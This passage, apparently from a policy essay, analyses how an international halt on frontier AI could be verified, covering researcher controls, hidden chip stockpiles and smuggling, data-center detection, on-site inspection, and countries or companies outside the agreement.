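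Dispersing a team might therefore lengthen breakout time even if every member kept their skills. Suppose a project depends on ten specialists, and each has a 10% chance each year of becoming unavailable through retirement, a new career or a move abroad. After five years, about six of the ten would still be available on average, but the chance that all ten would be is 0.5% (0.9^50). The six could train replacements, which would take less time than starting from nothing.

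The nuclear evidence does not show how much time this would add, as MacKenzie admits. Every country that built a bomb also had to make the material for it, so nobody can tell how long the design alone took. Many of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress how much judgment their work required. They were also describing modern warheads, which tolerate fewer mistakes than simple ones. Some of the record also counts against a long delay. Outside the United States, countries that built a bomb all seem to have succeeded at their first test, and three of the four that went on to build hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

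### How AI researchers differ

An agreement would first have to decide whose skills matter. Scher and colleagues collected the following estimates for the MIRI draft in 2025.

| Group | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with a very expensive training run | under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
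| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | several million to tens of millions |

The first figure comes from David Luan, who then ran an AI research laboratory at Amazon. It is one person's opinion, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the number of American bomb designers. The figure for technical staff is less certain than it looks. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors named in six companies' announcements and technical papers, then roughly doubled that number to allow for companies that publish no such list.

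In a group this small, a few defections could matter. If 12% of 150 people were willing to join a forbidden project, the same share as among the Russian grant recipients, the project could recruit 18 experienced leaders.

AI researchers are much better off than the Russians were. Leading companies pay them very well, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. Many could afford not to work for years. They could also find lawful jobs more easily than a bioweapons specialist could, because other parts of the software industry, finance and science want people who can program and analyze data. Poverty is therefore unlikely to drive AI researchers into a secret program, but their wealth also makes them expensive to influence with money.

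AI researchers may also be more willing to accept restraint, as the AI company employees' statement of September 2026 suggests. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists will sometimes restrain themselves. But the Asilomar rules let most of the field continue, whereas a halt to frontier AI would end many careers.

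Part of an AI researcher's skill is tacit. Someone managing a large training run has to judge whether a sudden jump in the error rate will correct itself or ruin weeks of work, and which results from small experiments will hold up in a bigger one. Bomb designers had to rely on judgment partly because they could test so rarely and because explosions destroyed nearby instruments. An AI experiment, by contrast, may take only hours and leaves a complete record, so new staff can learn quickly if they have plenty of chips. Under an agreement that also limited chips, they would have fewer chances to practice, and the loss of the old teams would matter more.

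Researchers often say that AI skills go out of date within a couple of years. This happens because the field advances, so skills would stay current longer under a halt. Someone returning after five years under the MIRI draft would be slower and would have forgotten some things, but the methods would be close to those they used before. Under Plan A, the field would keep advancing in public. Anyone who had left would fall behind, but thousands of others would be up to date and available for a breakout.

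AI systems already complete some research tasks unaided and could make up for some of the missing people. An engineer returning to an old project could ask a model to explain the code. If the models keep improving, a government planning a breakout may need only a few experienced people to direct the work, so controls on researchers would lengthen breakout time by less. A model could also reproduce more of the knowledge that someone leaving a company today would take with them.

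### What governments could offer researchers

The programs for former Soviet weapons scientists were meant to stop them from leaving for other countries, and the Russian government cooperated for most of the time the programs ran. Under an AI agreement, the researchers' own governments would be a greater concern. If the United States or China decided to break out, it could probably rehire most of its former AI researchers within weeks, whatever they had been doing. Job programs could keep skill from spreading to other countries and private groups, but they would restrain the United States and China only if the researchers had lost their skills or refused to come back.

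Safety research is the most obvious alternative job. It would use the researchers' talents, and many of them consider it important. But it overlaps with capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop to get AI to do what people want, also made chatbots good enough to sell. People who study powerful models every day would stay in practice, and their teams would stay together, so a large safety program would preserve latent capability even if nobody intended it to.

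It could also repeat the Energy Department's mistake. If companies received money for each safety researcher they employed, they would have a reason to relabel existing staff and recruit graduates, who would learn how to work on frontier models. An agreement could limit this by paying only people who were on an AI company's technical staff before a fixed date. Payroll records, rather than the researchers' own declarations, would show who qualified.

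Governments could instead pay researchers to stay away from frontier work. Some companies already do this to protect their secrets. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year so that they could not join a rival. California, where several of the leading developers are based, does not enforce noncompete clauses, so Congress would have to pass a law allowing them.

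At an illustrative rate of $1 million a year each, paying all 5,000 technical staff would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Winning public support for paying some of the country's richest employees not to work would be harder than finding the money. The payments would still be cheap compared with the value of a longer breakout time, provided the recipients honored the deal and others did not take their places.

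Paying researchers to stay away from AI work would do more to let their skills fade and their teams disperse than moving them to safety work, but it would leave fewer people to solve the problem that the halt is meant to give them time for. A reasonable compromise would be to pay the people best at running very large training runs to stay away, and let those who study how models behave continue under supervision. Many cases would be hard to decide because the best researchers often do both.

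The MIRI draft relies more on monitoring. Each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tells them what the rules forbid and collects reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and track where people who had worked on restricted topics were employed. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow center as a precedent for tracking employment, but GAO's experience is discouraging, because the Russian government would not even give the center the résumés of scientists the center was paying.

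Interviews also depend on whether people feel free to talk. The draft would let the researcher's own government oversee the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors unless an Iraqi official or a tape recorder was present, because they needed proof that they had not said too much. A Chinese researcher speaking to Americans might want the same proof, and so might an American with a security clearance speaking to Chinese officials.

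To encourage people to come forward anyway, the draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. The draft would also forbid retaliation, protect relatives and offer asylum. A 1992 US act similarly made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Governments could add cash rewards, though Scher and colleagues note that this might look like paying people to betray their country.

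### Restricting people for what they know

The most intrusive option is to limit where researchers may travel and whom they may work for. It would address the danger that worried officials in the 1990s, and the people affected might accept it. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But many of them had made their careers under state secrecy, whereas most AI researchers took jobs at private companies, doing legal work that their governments often encouraged.

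The main civil-liberties objection is that an agreement might restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who helped train a language model in 2024 might have to report each new job, answer a foreign official's questions and ask permission to go abroad, possibly for decades. The problem gets worse as the rules cover more people. An agreement could give a few hundred people individual attention, proper pay and a right of appeal, but a register of the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences would amount to surveillance of a profession.

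In the United States, such rules would also face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen who had used no classified documents. The courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates the right to free speech. Their best chance to do so came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case. MacKenzie writes that the attempt had drawn attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of its author's guesses.

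AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb design, because so much of it is already public and so many people can do it. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a military export, which shows that a government can restrict a kind of mathematics for a while. It gave up the restriction when businesses needed the same software to sell things online.

Limits on people can also push them toward a rival. In 1950 the United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. It then kept him from leaving for five years, apparently hoping that his knowledge of American rocketry would go out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's ballistic missiles. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes Russian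 students who opposed the war in Ukraine and fled to Europe, where companies and universities now turn them away because of export rules tightened in September 2025. Some of these students have moved to China.

American AI companies employ many researchers born in China, and an AI agreement could easily push some of them to leave for China, because officials would be tempted to watch them most closely. Their departure would matter less while both countries kept the agreement, since neither could lawfully use them for frontier work. If the agreement later collapsed, China would have gained some of the most experienced people in the field.

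Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. That may justify strict limits on what people do, such as banning them from joining or funding a forbidden project and imprisoning those who do. It is a weaker argument for travel bans, which would burden thousands of innocent people and would not stop their own government from rehiring them. A fairer arrangement would start with paid, voluntary commitments, require reporting only from the few hundred people with the rarest skills, and make governments justify each restriction to an independent court every year.

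## Secret programs inside the agreement

A government could keep its best researchers working on forbidden AI in an undeclared data center. The danger would depend on how many chips the program had, how quickly its methods improved and how long it stayed hidden. The best available estimates suggest that a major power could hide around 1% of the world's AI computing power. Such a program would start far behind the lawful developers, but better methods could make up much of the difference within a few years.

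### How many chips a government could hide

The most detailed public estimate of how many chips China could divert comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan competently.

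According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of the 2029 stock. This figure does not account for the chance that someone finds the program later. In the scenario itself, the secret program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

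The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret programs and that it remains very uncertain. The estimate covers only China. The United States has more chips and designs most of the advanced ones, so it might be able to hide a similar share more easily.

### What smuggling suggests

Nobody has yet hidden chips from an AI treaty, but smugglers have moved many past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

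Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each probably handled, and got 700,000.

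The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of it, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud finds detection rates of 25% and 33%. Epoch AI could not rule out a rate as low as 10% or as high as 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range, but both estimates drew on the same study of the gray market.

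These figures make Plan A's estimate look somewhat optimistic. The smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% would then be 22,000 to 310,000, and the low end of Epoch AI's interval is just below the top of that range. Excluding the 300,000 chips that had already attracted public allegations leaves about 360,000, or 1.6%, which is still above Plan A's range.

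The comparison isn't exact. Under Plan A, auditors would follow new chips from the factory to a licensed data center, which export officials do not do now. Many smuggled chips are probably also in ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors could find them once a deal began. But the smugglers were mostly private brokers, whereas a government could also divert chips from its own factories. It seems reasonable to treat 1.4% as a plausible outcome and to plan for something worse.

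Smuggling has also continued since 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September. If an agreement were signed now, American officials would not know where a large number of chips were.

### How far the program would get

The AI Futures Project expects a secret program to fall behind because it would have so little computing power for experiments. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold cut, then:

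time needed = time with all the research chips × 6^(number of tenfold cuts)

Suppose the 100 million chips used for research in 2029 could complete an intelligence explosion in a year. A secret program with 1.5 million chips would have 67 times fewer, or about 1.8 tenfold reductions, so it would need 26 years. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

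However, the program would also benefit from better methods, whether its own staff discovered them or the lawful developers published them. The table adds this effect by counting a threefold gain in efficiency as a threefold increase in chips. Plan A would need its regulators to achieve roughly the 1.5-fold rate, and Scher and colleagues cite threefold as an estimate of recent progress.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 2029 stock | No new methods | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Methods improve 3-fold a year |
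|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 126 years | 12 years | 5.5 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 years | 7 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 years | 6 years | 3.2 years |

If methods improve quickly, the number of hidden chips matters little. The largest stock in the table is 14 times the smallest, but in the last column it shortens the program by only a little over two years. The chips may also last only about five years. At the slower rate of improvement, most would fail before any of these programs finished, but at the faster rate nearly all the programs would finish in time.

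The calculation is sensitive to its starting point. The 100 million research chips would belong to many companies that duplicate each other's work. If one company with 20 million could complete the explosion in a year, a secret program with 1.5 million would need about seven and a half years without new methods, and about four with 1.5-fold improvement. The sixfold factor is also a guess. The project applied it to a tenfold cut, and nobody knows whether it holds for a hundredfold cut.

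One commenter argued that a far more efficient AI method could make even a small stock of chips dangerous. A common but very rough estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as one H100. In principle, 1.5 million H100s could run 15,000 brain-like programs at a hundred times human speed, each doing 25 years of thinking in three months. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but the brain is some evidence that today's methods use more computation than necessary.

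The AI Futures Project replied that this supports Plan A's preference for adding chips while restricting new methods, because methods, unlike chips, spread to secret programs. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret program from rediscovering the methods everyone else had agreed not to use. The lack of chips for experiments would slow it down, but a few good ideas might need little testing. The project partly concedes this, saying it doesn't know how much limits on large experiments slow the search for better methods.

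A secret program could also take shortcuts by stealing a permitted model's weights or training on its answers. The AI Futures Project lists both among the problems it has not solved. One of the project's researchers wrote that secret programs would be much more worrying if governments waited to make a deal until AI had already automated much of AI research, because those programs would then start with models that could do most of their work.

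### Finding the site

Someone looking for a secret program can start with the number of chips that should exist or with the buildings that might contain them. Counting chips works best if monitors control new production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that, if no new chips can escape the monitored channels, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement rather than throughout it.

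Public trade records already reveal some discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't show who has the servers. Epoch AI published the finding in September 2026, nine months to almost three years after the shipments.

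Large data centers are easier to find because they need so much power and cooling. If each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 500,000 of them would draw 700 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized nuclear reactor produces. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity.

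Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and they expect governments to locate them within days or weeks. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites of around 10,000. To find smaller clusters, domestic officials would have to use sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians who build data centers.

*How to Catch a GPU* is less optimistic about finding small sites. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog the largest AI data centers. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes these from other buildings, and a small site may not have enough of it to stand out. The search also has to cover many innocent buildings. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, counting only those their owners describe as data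 centers.

Satellites also have trouble telling one kind of data center from another. Scher and Thiergart rated both ordinary and infrared imaging as usable within a year, and suggested that a data center might stand out because it stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But they doubted that the images would show whether it contained AI chips. Inspectors would usually have to go inside to check, and if a country refused them entry, they might be unable to confirm what a suspicious image showed.

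*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, records from companies that sell data-center equipment, and public sources such as news reports. It also recommends that inspectors compare the plans of declared data centers with the finished buildings, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check that no room is missing from the plans.

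The table compares the main methods. The speeds are rough judgments, because nobody has tried these methods against a hidden AI program.

| Method | What it can reveal | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from production and sales records | Weeks with inspectors at factories; months or years from trade data | Doesn't reveal where the missing chips are |
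| Satellite images and heat | New construction, cooling equipment, steady warmth | Weeks to months for a large site | Cannot separate AI from other computing; misses small sites |
| Power records | Large, unexplained electricity use | Months | Other industries use as much, and the suspected state controls the records |
| Intelligence services | Orders, plans, purchases and the site itself | Anywhere from days to many years | Governments may be unable to share the evidence |
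| Resident inspectors | Missing chips, unusual work and absent staff at declared sites | Days to weeks | No direct view of undeclared sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The existence and purpose of a program | Unpredictable | Witnesses may be afraid, or may not know what they worked on |

A large secret program would have to hide its chips, electricity use, building and several hundred staff all at once. Each government could also watch for the others' programs without their permission, which matters if a treaty lets the suspected party block an inspection. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing for this purpose.

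### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments could begin monitoring without waiting for new technology. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips were doing. They could not change anything.

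Companies already collect most of this information. Researchers' experiments leave logs, and according to Choussat and Khoja most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. The inspectors could use AI agents to search the records and then look into anything suspicious themselves. This would let them enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without a person. Such a rule would be hard to check with software that monitors the chips from outside.

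The inspectors would learn their rival's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that a determined government can steal most of them anyway, because employees change jobs often and the companies' computer networks are vulnerable. That may be true of individual discoveries, but reading a company's records every day would be far more useful than occasional theft. The home government could pass what its inspectors learned to its own secret program, which would move that program toward the columns in the earlier table of hidden chips where methods improve faster.

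Whole-lab inspection also covers mainly known companies. To find hidden programs, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' production and sales records, with satellite images and electricity use as additional checks. They think the industry is concentrated enough for auditors to count the chips with confidence. The smuggling figures are a reason to doubt this for chips already sold, though the count should become more reliable as monitored chips replace old ones that wear out.

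Inspectors could still help find a hidden program indirectly. They would know which researchers were at work, so they might notice if twenty of the best moved to an obscure institute. They could also ask why a company had bought more chips than its logs accounted for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Whole-lab inspection might cover much of the period before better equipment is ready, if both countries were willing to give up so much secrecy.

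### How soon the others would know

We have no record of how long a hidden AI program stays secret, and the nuclear cases vary. Western governments exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, several years after construction began but more than two years before the plant enriched any uranium. Syria spent about six years building a secret reactor before American officials obtained conclusive evidence of it in 2007, when it was nearly ready to operate. In both cases outsiders had years to find the site because construction was slow. Companies now build large data centers in a year or two, so outsiders could have less time to find a secret one.

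Several weak detection methods could add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month chip accounting and whistleblowers each have a 1% chance of exposing a secret program, and satellites and intelligence services each have a 2% chance. Together they have a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99² × 0.98²), so detection would take 17 months on average. About half of such programs would stay secret for a year, but only 3% would stay secret for five years.

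This would be reassuring if a program needed ten years, but much less so if it needed two. The example is also too optimistic because it assumes that every program is equally easy to find. If one program in five were so well hidden that the combined chance of detection was only 0.5% a month, about 17% of all programs would survive five years, and most of the survivors would be the well-hidden ones. After several years without a detection, inspectors could be fairly sure that there was no careless program, but less sure about a careful one.

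The AI Futures Project hopes new technology will eventually settle the question. It wants governments to speed up work on reliable lie detectors and on AI auditors that can examine secret records without revealing them. One of its researchers expects these to make everyone very confident by 2040 that no secret program exists. The project acknowledges that lie detectors also carry dangers, and wants researchers to develop them openly so that no single government controls them. Neither technology would help during the first years of an agreement, when the most chips would be missing.

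Early evidence would also be ambiguous. A 0.5% error in the records of 200 million H100-equivalents would leave a discrepancy of one million, twice the size of the secret program in Plan A's scenario. Officials would have to decide whether the cause was bad bookkeeping, ordinary smuggling or a state program. The suspected government would presumably blame bookkeeping, and it would often be right. Unless the parties had agreed in advance how large a discrepancy entitled them to inspect a site, they could spend much of the response window arguing about the count.

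## Countries and companies outside the agreement

A country that never signed the agreement could openly recruit researchers, buy chips and train models while the signatories paused their own AI development. It could also host companies that wanted to avoid the rules.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would match the frontier in about six months if the United States halted alone, and that the next closest actor would take a couple of years if China halted too. They added that it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

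### How close the others are

The six-month estimate still looks reasonable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Raschka's December 2026 figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but even a small gap in test scores can take months to close.

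There is much less evidence about everyone else. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as an Anthropic model from October 2024, which suggests a lag of at least six months. The margin of error is wide, and at its lower end Mistral's model was no better than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which would mean a lag of more than two years. The comparison is also a year and a half old.

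Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, which leaves 18% in all other countries. That share of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 is about 4 million. Any country with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

So far hardly anyone has used those chips to train frontier models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind such models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that runs to August 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. Many of the chips abroad belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. The United States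 could order these companies to switch off their foreign data centers, but the host country might seize the buildings first.

Governments outside the United States are trying to change this by backing projects that serve their national interests. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although Epoch AI notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's computing power, and the rest of the world, apart from the United States and China, about 11%. Their combined share would hardly change, but they would have far more chips.

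A rich country that already has the chips could probably catch up to the frontier in less than a couple of years. It could download an open-weight model that was only months behind when the halt began, and the frontier would not move in the meantime. Going beyond the frontier would be slower. By the same arithmetic as for secret programs, an outsider with 500,000 chips might need five to ten years to complete an intelligence explosion. Unlike a secret program, it could keep adding chips openly.

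### A newcomer with enough chips

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country that starts well behind. China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. A non-signatory then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a facility to house them. Such a run would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. Finke uses this case as a pessimistic test, and thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier development would sign.

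The cap in the example is roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. According to Epoch AI data cited by Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Finke would therefore let members leave the agreement at four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of the newcomer.

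The table extends the example to the end of the training run. It assumes the newcomer is as unprepared as the chip owner in the earlier example, but can do its three months of preparation while building. The gigawatt site holds about 700,000 H100s, and the others hold 100,000. For smuggled chips, the table uses the average rate at which smugglers supplied China through 2025, about 17,000 H100-equivalents a month.

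| Newcomer's starting point | Time to complete 10^26 FLOP | Time to complete 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in a working data center | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Has the chips, builds a site in 4 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| Smuggles the chips while building | 7.5 months | 13 months |
| Has the chips, builds a gigawatt site in 12 months | 12 months | 13 months |

A newcomer in a hurry would do better to build the smaller site, even for the larger training run. The other parties would have some warning, because satellite images would show a large building going up. They would have little or no warning if a country already had a working data center.

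Finke points out that construction could be quicker if the cap were low enough for a small data center to reach it. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 chips could finish a run at the limit in three days, so a newcomer would not need to build anything. The newcomer would still be far below today's frontier, but it could immediately do more than the agreement allowed any member to do.

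### What a newcomer could not make

The example assumes a newcomer already has the chips, which are the hardest thing for it to get. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

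China's attempt to replace these suppliers shows how long a determined outsider might need. The main obstacle is lithography, the process of projecting circuit patterns onto silicon. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An older type, immersion DUV, can produce fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), a Chinese state company plans to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. Many of the Chinese machine's critical parts still come from Japan. China has an EUV prototype that has produced EUV light but no chips.

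Forecasts for immersion machines, the older type, differ by years. The bank UBS expects China to produce them in high volume within two to five years, and thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives the mid-2030s for immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV. Part of the difference is that UBS forecast when China could build many machines, while the AI Futures Project forecast when chipmakers would use them for advanced chips on a commercial scale.

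The second forecast relies on ASML's history. In one version, the forecasters matched China's best immersion machine in 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. From there, ASML took eight years to build a suitable machine, and its customers took 11 to begin commercial production. At the same pace, China would reach these points in 2033 and 2036. China could go faster by avoiding ASML's dead ends, hiring its former staff or stealing its designs. It could also go slower, because an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and China's suppliers are less experienced. The forecasters call the effect of AI on this work a large source of uncertainty. An outsider might use open-weight models to speed up its engineering, but it would still have to test the machines.

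Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make AI chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Some of those chips would use stockpiled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese fast memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These comparisons describe a race, however, and the frontier would be easier to reach if an agreement froze it. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, regardless of how many chips Nvidia was making. Huawei's software is one reason to doubt that figure. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. But a country with several quiet years to fix such problems might well succeed.

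Few other countries could match even China's progress in chipmaking, so most outsiders would have to buy equipment from abroad. Buying is also quicker for China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An agreement therefore depends heavily on the few places that make the equipment. If Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands stayed out and kept selling, the controls on everyone else would achieve little.

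Power is a weaker barrier. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which many countries could supply. Less efficient chips need more. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 50% more power per H100-equivalent, even before cooling.

### Companies that move abroad

An AI company could also move from a signatory country to one with no AI rules. Its weights and code would fit in a suitcase, and one small cargo ship could carry its hardware. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to bring their chips under monitoring, which is ample time to load a ship. To prevent this, governments would need to stop exports no later than the day they announced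 the deal.

Shipping offers a precedent. Owners register vessels in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, often to avoid taxes and labor rules at home, and these three flags of convenience cover more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Countries with busy ports could not stop this, but they could inspect any ship that docked. Since 1982, European port authorities have shared their inspection results and detained unsafe ships, whatever their flag.

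The United States took a similar approach with foreign banks. A 2010 law required them to report their American customers' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than a hundred governments made arrangements for their banks to comply.

Both measures worked because shipowners and banks needed access to large markets. An AI company abroad would need customers too, and MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-signatories, partly so that less cautious firms could not undercut those that obeyed the rules. But a company with patient investors and enough chips could do without customers for years while it used its models for research, so cutting off its chip supply would hurt it more than an import ban.

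The MIRI draft also has rules that follow people abroad. Citizens and companies of member states could not fund, host, teach, equip or supervise banned research anywhere, and MIRI wants researchers who try to evade the rules by moving to risk arrest. This would deter someone who hoped to come home. It would do less about a researcher who settled abroad for good. (Volunteers who train models together over the internet might not need a host country at all.)

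### Incentives, penalties and the nuclear holdouts

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would first offer countries benefits for joining. Members could use its data centers for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, then face sanctions. If one of them moved toward superintelligence anyway, the coalition could use cyberattacks and, as a last step, seize or disable the hardware.

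The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with about 190 members, has a long record of similar measures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons.

- India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries responded by coordinating their export controls, which slowed India's civilian program but did not stop further tests in 1998. The United States lifted most of its resulting sanctions within three years, and in 2008 the suppliers agreed to trade with India although it had still not joined.
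- Pakistan received billions of dollars in American aid during the 1980s, while it was working on a bomb, because the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.
- Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States never punished it.
- North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite severe sanctions.

MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with countries that defy such rules. North Korea is a poor example of prevention, since it acquired nuclear weapons. In the other three cases, penalties seem to have been weakest when the country enforcing them wanted something else from the holdout. The United States and China could avoid this problem as long as they cooperated. If they grew suspicious of each other, either might protect a friendly non-signatory and quietly use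 that country's data centers as a hedge.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had more success with countries that had less reason to want a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil joined later in the decade. France and China, which the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. An AI agreement might also grow slowly, but it could tolerate far fewer holdouts. MIRI describes the treaty's level of adherence as the minimum to aim for, but also argues that a single incautious project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. By that standard, the treaty's four holdouts in half a century would be too many.

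Force would be the last resort, and its record is mixed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger program in secret. Sabotage carries less risk of war but may gain little time. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI coalition would have an advantage, because an outsider under tight export controls could not easily replace wrecked chips. Export controls should therefore come first. They would also keep the outsider's stock of chips small and make it harder to replace those that wear out.

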